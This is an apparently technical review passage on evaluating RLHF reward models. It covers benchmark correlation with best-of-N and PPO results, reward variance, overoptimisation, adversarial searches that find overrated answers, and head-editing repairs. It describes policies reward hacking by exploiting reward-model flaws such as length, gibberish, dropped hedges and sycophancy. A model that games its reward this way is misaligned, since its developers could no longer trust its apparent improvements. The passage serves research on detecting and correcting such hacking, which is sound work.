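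Someone who knew about a flaw in a reward model could write 70 preference pairs that target it, and the model would get all 70 wrong. But its accuracy would be 0% whether the policy wrote answers that exploit the flaw one time in ten or never, so the score wouldn't show how much damage to expect in training.

Training a policy may find a rare error more slowly than best-of-N does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of its average reward. Each answer affects the gradient in proportion to its current probability, so wrong scores on very improbable answers barely change training. In the simplest case, with two answers and one parameter for each, a bad answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about nine times as long to reach a probability of one half as one that starts at 1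 in 100.

The guarantee holds only for a fixed amount of training, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It is consistent with the calculation from Dandapanthula and colleagues, in which rare bad answers took over, because that calculation describes the optimal policy, which a short run may never get close to. A rare answer can become common sooner if it resembles other answers that earn high rewards, since making those answers more likely makes the rare one more likely too.

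### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N and PPO

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a policy against each reward model and testing the result is too expensive to do routinely. A benchmark is a useful substitute only if its scores predict those test results.

Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning and instruction following. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87, so the benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the variation in that quality.

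Scores on the factuality section correlated most strongly with the results, and scores on the mathematics section predicted performance on mathematics and code well. But the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among the few best models a developer might choose between. Best-of-16 is also weak optimisation, and would pick a bad answer only 1.6% of the time in the rare-error example. A correlation at N = 16 is therefore little evidence about errors that appear only under stronger optimisation.

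The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the one trained without a reward model.

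For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint over several training settings, so the results don't show how far quality fell after its peak.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did badly in PPO. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both share the same Llama base model and differ only in later training, yet the mismatch lowered the results sharply, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. Results also fell, though less, when the reward model was trained only on Skywork data while PPO used prompts from the Tulu mixture.

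The team ran PPO only with reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, so the experiment doesn't cover more distant combinations, such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to their own policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

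For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same reinforcement-learning recipe. It also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better result on Arena-Hard, and it describes vulnerability to reward hacking as more decisive. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but its answer length was much more stable with the largest.

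### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks all of a policy's answers correctly, best-of-N will always pick the best answer in the sample, even if the scores differ by only a millionth. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps, because it makes an answer more likely the further its score is above average, so the policy hardly changes if all the scores are nearly equal.

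Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the gaps with a quantity called reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − average reward)²

where y runs over the answers that π writes to x. It also equals half the average squared difference in score between two independently sampled answers. A reward model has low variance for a policy if it gives similar scores to the answers that the policy usually writes.

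Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so reward models must be put on a common scale before their variances are compared. Even then, a reward model may have a wide range of scores overall but low variance for a particular policy. It could, for example, give −1 to nonsense and scores between 0.50 and 0.53 to everything the policy is likely to write. Even if it ranked every response correctly, it would provide a very weak training signal.

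Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

if other properties of the policy and the training are held fixed. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof first shows that the gradient of the training objective is small when the variance is low. That isn't enough by itself, since the gradient could grow quickly once training begins. The rest of the proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

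The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above the rest, however it orders the others.

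The researchers tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the mix of pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. They also made a copy of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the five proxies, the copy and the original, all on the same scale.

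| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward rose much more slowly with the copy than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so accuracy mattered more later in the run.

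After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers, it was −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is normally harmful. They also note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

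The table also shows a problem with using other models' answers in a benchmark. The proxy trained on no pairs from the policy had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback and the lowest on the policy's own answers. Reward models with this combination of accuracies did poorly at improving the gold reward and tended to cause reward hacking.

Since variance depends on the policy, the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. The team trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model gave the highest gold reward for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce the best answers. Low variance for particular policies may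 also explain the effect of lineage in the RewardBench 2 study.

Most of these experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the other samples. GRPO usually also divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the gaps for one prompt. The slowdown with the altered copy of ArmoRM might therefore be smaller under GRPO. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's practical implications hold for both algorithms, but they used GRPO only when comparing different policies, not with the altered copy.

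### Errors that help

In 2026, Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, divided reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. In their analysis, errors on very improbable answers are benign. So is a wrong score below the policy's starting average, which generally only keeps an answer from becoming more common.

The beneficial errors involve mediocre answers that the policy writes often. With a perfect reward, such an answer scores above average early in training, so its probability grows. Because the answer is common, its probability grows faster than that of a better but rarer answer, and the policy can stay near the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this. A benchmark that paired the mediocre answer with a worse one would count the same error as a failure.

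Shang and colleagues used this theory to modify the accuracy calculation, weighting each wrong ranking by how much it should harm training. Across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, the new measures usually correlated better with the results of reinforcement learning than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The new measures also require information about the policy, so they can't produce a single ranking of reward models for every policy.

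### How well accuracy predicts overoptimisation

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, its accuracy would determine how much of an apparent improvement is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work this out for regressional Goodhart with normally distributed rewards and noise. Let s be the share of the proxy reward's variance that comes from the gold reward, which in this case is also the share of any gain that is real on average. Wen and colleagues solve their equation numerically, but it has an exact solution:

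accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

A reward model with 75% accuracy on random pairs has s = 0.5, so half of any gain is real. At 60% accuracy, less than a tenth is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is.

To see whether actual reward models follow this curve, the team trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For every combination they compared two policies, one optimised against the proxy and one optimised against the gold reward model, and calculated

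(gain in gold reward from the proxy) / (gain in gold reward from the gold reward model)

The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Combinations of proxy and gold reward model with similar accuracy could still behave very differently. With one gold reward model, the gold reward barely fell as N increased, but with another it fell clearly under almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Noise alone can't produce such a fall, so these reward models must have had other kinds of error.

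The experiment may make accuracy look like a better guide than it normally is. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how many random label errors their training data contained. Released reward models also differ in their biases, which accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures less well.

Wen and colleagues then varied the test pairs. Using only answers written by the policy didn't consistently improve the predictions, and the quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. The researchers suggest that PPO optimises harder, so it matters more whether the reward model can rank the best answers correctly. If so, a benchmark that pairs good answers with clearly flawed ones may be least useful for methods that optimise hard,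 such as PPO.

The benchmark's mathematics section also predicted PPO results on mathematics prompts poorly. Accuracy on its pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those results, compared with 0.61 with best-of-N results on the same prompts. PPO changes one set of weights for all prompts, so what the policy learns from one subject can affect its answers in another.

### Designing a benchmark to match

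*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests which benchmark designs track overoptimisation. It uses 14 open reward models, some of which score a whole solution while others score each step. It covers only mathematics, where the correct answer determines which solution is better.

For each reward model, they ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 solutions per problem and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the results. They did this once for the proxy reward and once for the true result, then defined the degree of overoptimisation as

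γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A γ of 0 means that the proxy reward and the true result rise together. The measure doesn't distinguish a reward model that a policy can hack from one that is uninformative, since both leave a gap between the curves. But it did predict performance, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. It was also closely related to best-of-64 results, including on a separate set of Chinese exam problems.

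Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring over 500,000 solutions, so the team looked for a test that would give a similar ranking with less computation. They tried 16 designs, each with a different way of choosing correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives r² for some of these designs. Here, r² is the share of the variation in γ that the test accounts for, and γ is based on whether the selected solutions were correct.

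| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², Mistral-based policy | r², Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

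RewardBench's mathematics section uses the design in the top row, which barely predicted γ. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while solutions written by language models averaged 407. Having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step removed much of this difference.

The three-style design, which follows RM-Bench, did better, but not as well as comparing solutions from many different models. Rewriting one incorrect solution in three styles tests the same mistake each time, whereas solutions from several models contain different mistakes. A policy in training will also make many kinds of mistakes.

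With only 14 reward models, the exact figures are uncertain. For the Mistral-based policy, the 95% interval for the r² of 0.41 runs from about 0.03 to 0.76, and the one for 0.94 runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. Large differences between designs are therefore more reliable than the ranking of designs with similar values. The test problems came from MATH500, which the team also used to measure γ, so the highest figures could be lower on new problems.

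The design that best matched γ wasn't the best predictor of training results. One test with an r² of about 0.9 for γ accounted for 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another accounted for more than 83%. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ is a useful guide for designing benchmarks but shouldn't become the goal.

RewardHackBench only partly fits these findings. Its legal pairs are matched in length and structure, which should help, but each question has only one hacked answer, always from GPT-5-mini. Adding several hacked answers per question, from different language models and with different mistakes, would bring the benchmark closer to the designs that worked in mathematics. It is unknown whether those designs work as well for legal questions, because correctness is harder to define in law.

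Results from 2026 vary a great deal with the task and the measure:

- *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on them. When a verdict counted only if the reasoning behind it was also sound, the correlation was 0.95. All the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, so there was little variation for ordinary accuracy to explain. Scalar reward models give no reasons, so developers can't apply this check to them.
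- *Personalized RewardBench* reports an apparently excellent score of 0.93 for its agreement with PPO results on one ranking measure, NDCG. The ordinary rank correlation was only 0.37. Another benchmark in the same comparison had an NDCG of 0.66 with a rank correlation of 0.03, so a high NDCG is weak evidence of agreement.
- *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations. Scores on that benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values imply that only nine reward models were in the comparison, far too few to establish that the specialised benchmark predicts better. The experimenters judged the answers by their similarity to a counsellor's reply, which may not be the same as being helpful.

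### Searching for failures directly

Another approach is to use a policy to find a reward model's errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Such disagreement suggests that the first model has overrated the answer.

The Adv-RM tests used three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. Four people compared the resulting answers with ordinary ones without knowing which method had produced each. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attack's answer higher but the people preferred the ordinary one. The table compares Adv-RM with a policy trained on the reward model alone for three times the length that gave the best quality.

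| Reward model | Size | Adv-RM | Prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340B | 79% | 18% |

People judged about 50 answers per method, so each figure below 100% has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. None of RewardHackBench's 13 subcategories covers these flaws. The attacks on the Skywork model worked slightly on the others, but attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. A fixed list of such flaws would therefore probably miss most of the flaws in a new reward model.

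*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that even the scalar reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 can score meaningless text above good reference answers.

Ordinary training is less dangerous than these success rates imply, because the search policy was trained to find answers that a second reward model scores poorly. The last column is closer to what a developer would see. Even after prolonged training, policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The attacks show that optimisation can reach serious errors, but not that a normal training run will.

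Retraining provides evidence about normal runs. Bukharin and colleagues added around 1,000 pairs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each with an ordinary answer as chosen and an overrated answer as rejected. They retrained the model from scratch, searched it for new failures and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the original, according to language-model judges and another reward model. In a separate synthetic test with a gold reward model, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall as training continued.

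The original reward model scored 83.3% on RewardBench, and the retrained one scored 84.0%. A developer comparing these scores would have had little reason to prefer the retrained model, although it was safe to train on for much longer. The scores were close because RewardBench contains few answers like the ones the search had found.

Performance peaked at around 1,000 added pairs, perhaps because the overrated answers were too similar to one another. Two rounds tripled the total computing time for training the reward model and the policy, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 chips. The search relies on a second reward model to detect overrated answers, so it will miss any that both models overrate.

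## What editing and retraining a reward model reveal about its weaknesses

Retraining a reward model on its own failures can make it safer to optimise, as the Adv-RM experiment showed, but it takes a lot of computing time. Editing only the reward head, the list of weights that turns the last hidden state into a score, takes less. Such an edit also tests where a weakness comes from. If subtracting one direction from the head stops a failure, the hidden state already distinguished gold answers from hacked ones, and the head weighted the difference wrongly. If every such edit does damage elsewhere, the bias is probably entangled with something the reward model needs.

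### How HARVE edits the head

Liu and colleagues designed HARVE for scalar reward models with open weights. It involves no training and takes its directions from the legal training pairs in RewardHackBench:

1. Take the model's three or four weakest legal subcategories as the targets.
2. Within each target, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning that it scores the hacked answer higher.
3. For each of these pairs, subtract the gold answer's hidden state from the hacked answer's. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This is the hacking direction for that subcategory.
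4. Find perpendicular directions that span the same subspace as the hacking directions, so that the edit doesn't subtract any overlap twice.
5. Project the reward head w onto the subspace and subtract α times the projection.

With P for the projection, the edited head is

w_new = w − αPw

Suppose the original reward head is w = (3, 4) and the only hacking direction is (1, 0). The projection of w onto that direction is (3, 0), and subtracting α times this projection gives an edited head of (0, 4) at α = 1 and (−0.75, 4) at α = 1.25. Under the original head, a gold answer with hidden state (1, 2) scores 11 and a hacked one with (2, 2) scores 14. At α = 1 both score 8. At α = 1.25 the gold answer scores 7.25 and the hacked one scores 6.5.

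The same arithmetic applies to real reward models. On the training pairs that fooled the model, the edit multiplies the hacked answers' average lead in each target by exactly 1 − α. At α = 1 the average lead is zero, but the hacked answer can still lead in many pairs, so it is unsurprising that all eight of the strengths Liu and colleagues chose exceed 1. Above 1, the edited head penalises the hacking directions instead of ignoring them. At α = 2.50, RM-Mistral's edited head penalises each direction 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded it.

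A penalty does harm when an answer has the feature for a good reason. Suppose a strong answer has the hidden state (2, 2) because it cites real cases, and a slightly weaker one has (1, 1.9). The original head scores them 14 and 10.6, which is the right order. At α = 1.25, the edited head ranks the weaker answer first, with 6.85 against 6.5 for the strong one.

Liu and colleagues support the choice of fooled pairs by measuring the cosine between each hacking direction and the reward head. It averages 0.24 for directions based on fooled pairs and −0.05 for directions based on all pairs. But the average for fooled pairs is guaranteed to be positive. A pair counts as fooled only if the shift from gold to hacked raises the score, so the average of such shifts must raise it too. Results on new pairs are much better evidence that the directions matter.

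In the smaller InternLM2 model, the direction for reasoning slanted towards the user has a cosine of 0.68 with the head, so it accounts for 47% of the head's squared length. None of RM-Mistral's directions accounts for more than about 2%. Editing the InternLM2 head therefore changes much more of what the model rewards in general than editing RM-Mistral's head does.

### What the edit changed

The table gives results before and after the edit. The first two pairs of figures are gold-preference rates on the RewardHackBench test set. These rates are pooled over pairs, so the target rates differ slightly from the simple averages given earlier. "Other" includes the LLMBar pairs and the remaining legal pairs. The last column is accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

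| Reward model | α | Target subcategories | Other subcategories | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
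| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The average gain on the targets is 24.0 points in the paper's table but 21.1 in its text. The average gain on RM-Bench works out to 5.3 points from the table, but the text gives 2.4. For Skywork-Llama-3.1, the gain on the targets is 18.5 points in the table and 10.5 in the text. The text may describe an earlier run. Both versions show large gains on the targets, but the exact sizes need checking.

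The text also reports gains on the other subcategories for all eight models, but the table shows small drops for three. GRM fell by 3 pairs, Skywork-Llama-3.1 by 11 and the larger InternLM2 model by 13. Most of these losses are on polished errors, one of the LLMBar categories. A separate analysis in the paper of only the legal pairs does show gains for all eight models, which may be the source of the claim.

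The most encouraging result comes from the off-topic answers, which are also LLMBar pairs. Liu and colleagues didn't use these pairs to calculate the directions, yet after the edit the smallest Skywork model got 38 more of the 226 right and RM-Mistral got 41 more. Directions calculated from legal answers evidently capture something that also misleads these models about everyday instructions.

### Reasons for caution

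Four of the 31 hacking directions are averages over only three fooled pairs each, so they include a lot that is specific to those questions. For example, if the question-specific part of each shift were three times as long as the part that all such pairs share, and pointed in an unrelated direction for each pair, the average of three shifts would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the shared direction, compared with 0.83 for an average of 20. A different sample of training pairs could therefore produce a noticeably different edit.

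RM-Bench isn't a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues considered its results when they chose α for each model. They also report only the hard comparisons, on which a head that penalises elaborate answers will do well even if it is no better at judging content. GRM's accuracy on hard chat comparisons rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but we can't tell how much of this gain comes from a bias against elaborate answers without its accuracy on the easy comparisons, where the elaborate answer is correct. One model, RM-Mistral, accounts for half of the average gain on RM-Bench.

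Some of the gains on the targets may come from GPT-5-mini's writing style. GPT-5-mini wrote every hacked legal answer, so an edited head may be penalising that style as well as the flaws, which would raise the score on test pairs with the same author. The gains on off-topic answers suggest that style isn't the whole explanation, since those pairs are older than GPT-5-mini. Researchers could measure the effect of style by calculating a direction from GPT-5-mini rewrites without the flaws, editing the head along it, and checking how much of the gain this reproduces.

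Nobody has yet trained a policy against an edited head, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Is it only length?

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out what the hacking directions consist of. They took gold answers from non-target subcategories and compared the hidden states of the longest quarter with those of the shortest. They call the difference the style direction, since longer answers also tend to be more detailed and confident. The hacking directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the style direction.

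They argue that this overlap reflects more than length, because the shift along the style direction within a pair had a correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. This is weak evidence because most pairs have nearly equal lengths, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. Where lengths did vary, the correlation could be high, such as 0.74 for the smallest Skywork model on made-up sources.

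In the hedge-stripping pairs, the hacked answer drops words such as "likely" and "generally". The two answers differ by about one token on average, so length can't explain why the models score the hacked one higher. Yet the hacking directions from these pairs have an average cosine of 0.42 with the style direction. Removing hedges thus moves the hidden state partly the way a longer answer does, which suggests that the style direction contains something like confidence.

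Liu and colleagues then split each hacking direction into the part along the style direction and the remainder. On the targets, removing only the style part lowered the gold-preference rate by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that hacking arises from directions that interact.

However, the reward head is linear, so the two parts can't interact in the score. At equal strength, their effects on the average lead add up. The surplus may arise because the gold-preference rate counts only wins. For example, a hacked answer might lead by 1.0, with 0.6 from style and 0.4 from the remainder. At α = 1.25, removing style leaves it ahead by 0.25 and removing the remainder leaves it ahead by 0.5, but removing both puts it behind by 0.25. The rate improves only when both parts are removed, although each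 contributes separately to the lead.

Removing the style direction also affected the models very differently. GRM gained 8.6 points on its targets, while the smaller InternLM2 model lost 15.4 on its targets and 11.2 on the other legal subcategories. In that InternLM2 model, the direction must carry useful information about quality as well as bias. The experiment therefore supports the view that hacking involves more than length, but it doesn't show how many separate mechanisms there are. A more direct test of that would compare the full subspace with a single direction averaged over all the fooled pairs.

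### Was fine-tuning a fair rival?

Liu and colleagues compared HARVE with two fine-tuned versions of each reward model. Both versions were trained on the 157 legal training pairs plus general pairs from Skywork's older preference data, 471 for one version and 785 for the other. On the targets, HARVE beat the better fine-tuned version by an average of 16.6 points according to the paper's table, or 13.7 according to its text.

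The fine-tuning was light, with a low learning rate and about 118 or 177 updates. It used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The reward head stayed frozen, so fine-tuning couldn't make the kind of change HARVE makes. Several models' scores hardly changed. The larger InternLM2 model, for instance, went from 73.2% to 75.4% on its targets. Liu and colleagues also chose HARVE's strength separately for each model but tried only two mixtures for fine-tuning.

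The comparison on target subcategories also favours HARVE because HARVE concentrates on a model's weakest subcategories, while the fine-tuning data covered all eight legal ones. On the other subcategories, the better fine-tuned version beat HARVE for five of the eight models. Over all 967 test pairs, RM-Mistral got 776 right when fine-tuned with more general data and 778 with HARVE. FsfairX got 757 and 762 right, respectively.

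HARVE is a good way to fix a few known weaknesses with few resources, but the experiment doesn't show that editing is generally better than training. It lacks a comparison with a reward head trained on the same 157 pairs while the rest of the network is frozen. That training would adjust the same weights as HARVE, and it could use the pairs the model already gets right to limit the damage.

### Removing one feature at a time

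Fein, Lamparth and colleagues repaired their reward models in a closely related way, which Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping. They compare the average hidden states of answers with and without a feature, such as an opening expression of doubt, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then remove that direction from the hidden state h before the head scores it. For a linear head,

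w · (h − α(p · h)p) = (w − α(w · p)p) · h

The right-hand side is HARVE's edit with a single direction. The two methods differ mainly in where the direction comes from. Fein and colleagues derive it from answers that differ in one chosen feature, whether or not those answers fool the model. They normally set α = 1, so the feature no longer affects the head's score.

This worked for length and for expressions of uncertainty. After the repair, every model tended to prefer the direct version when it had ranked the options correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. The repair also significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models. With all the repairs combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test ruled out only a loss of 5 points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

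An experiment with stated confidence shows how much the strength matters. As in the earlier test, the figures are correlations between a reward model's preferred confidence label and its accuracy, so higher is better.

| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
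| AllenAI-Llama-3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At α = 1.5, the useful relationship has almost vanished in all four. HARVE uses different directions, but the same could happen there because its strengths run from 1.10 to 2.50. RewardHackBench wouldn't detect this, because the hedge-stripping pairs test only whether a reward model gives lower scores to unjustified confidence, and there are no matching pairs in which the confidence is justified.

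Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce sycophancy, measured as agreement with mistaken users, without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. HARVE raised the rate on RewardHackBench's sycophancy category for all eight models, so it appears to do better. But that category doesn't measure agreement with users who are right, so a head that penalised all agreement could score well on it.

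Fein and colleagues also tested the length repair with best-of-N selection. On everyday requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected answers won more length-adjusted comparisons for four of the five reward models. On school maths, the share of correct selections rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. They built a new length direction for the everyday requests instead of reusing the one from maths, so one direction may not work for every kind of prompt.

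### Ensembles

Before researchers edited reward heads, a popular remedy was to combine several reward models, because an answer that exploits one model's errors may not score highly on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reduced overoptimisation by using a conservative combination of the models' scores, such as the lowest, as the reward.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

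The RewardHackBench counts given earlier imply that GRM, FsfairX and RM-Mistral made the same error on at least 14 of the 20 hedge-stripping training pairs, with all three preferring the hacked answer. An ensemble of these models would fail on those pairs whether it used their average score or their lowest, because both are higher for the hacked answer when every member scores that answer higher.

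Ensembles can help more when the members disagree, as the smallest Skywork model and the larger InternLM2 model often did on made-up sources. But the developer first has to put the scores on a common scale, and every member has to evaluate every answer. Fein and colleagues point out that an ensemble also can't target a specific bias for removal.

### When a repair moves the problem

Successfully correcting one bias in a reward model can still make the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) describes how suppressing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another that is correlated with it.

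A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, while people care only about quality. A repair removes length from the score. Suppose also that the three features are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers. Under exponential reweighting with pressure β, the repair then changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

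change in confidence = −β · Cov(length, confidence)

change in quality = −β · Cov(length, quality)

compared with training on the unrepaired score. Long answers often contain more hedges, so length and confidence may have a negative covariance. The old reward for length was then holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The table shows four starting policies at β = 1.

| Starting policy | Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
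|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The repair succeeds with policy A. With policy B, it improves quality but adds overconfidence. With C, it replaces one bias with another and lowers quality. With D, it removes something that was helping. Because the reward model and the repair are the same in all four cases, a benchmark with a fixed set of answers gives the same result each time, even if it measures true quality perfectly. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a similar set of four policies.

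In the paper's own example, the covariance with the second feature is positive for B and C, so that feature becomes less common after the repair. The paper defines substitution as a change in either direction, which is broader than the word's usual meaning. The proof also holds for the signs used here.

The theorem shows that a fixed benchmark can't guarantee a good outcome, though its scores may still help predict one. The theorem assumes that the benchmark's answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they came from that policy and β were known, researchers could reweight them to estimate what training would do. The estimate would be poor if training favoured answers that were rare in the sample.

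### The evidence for substitution

To look for the effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens and ran four seeds each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
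| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

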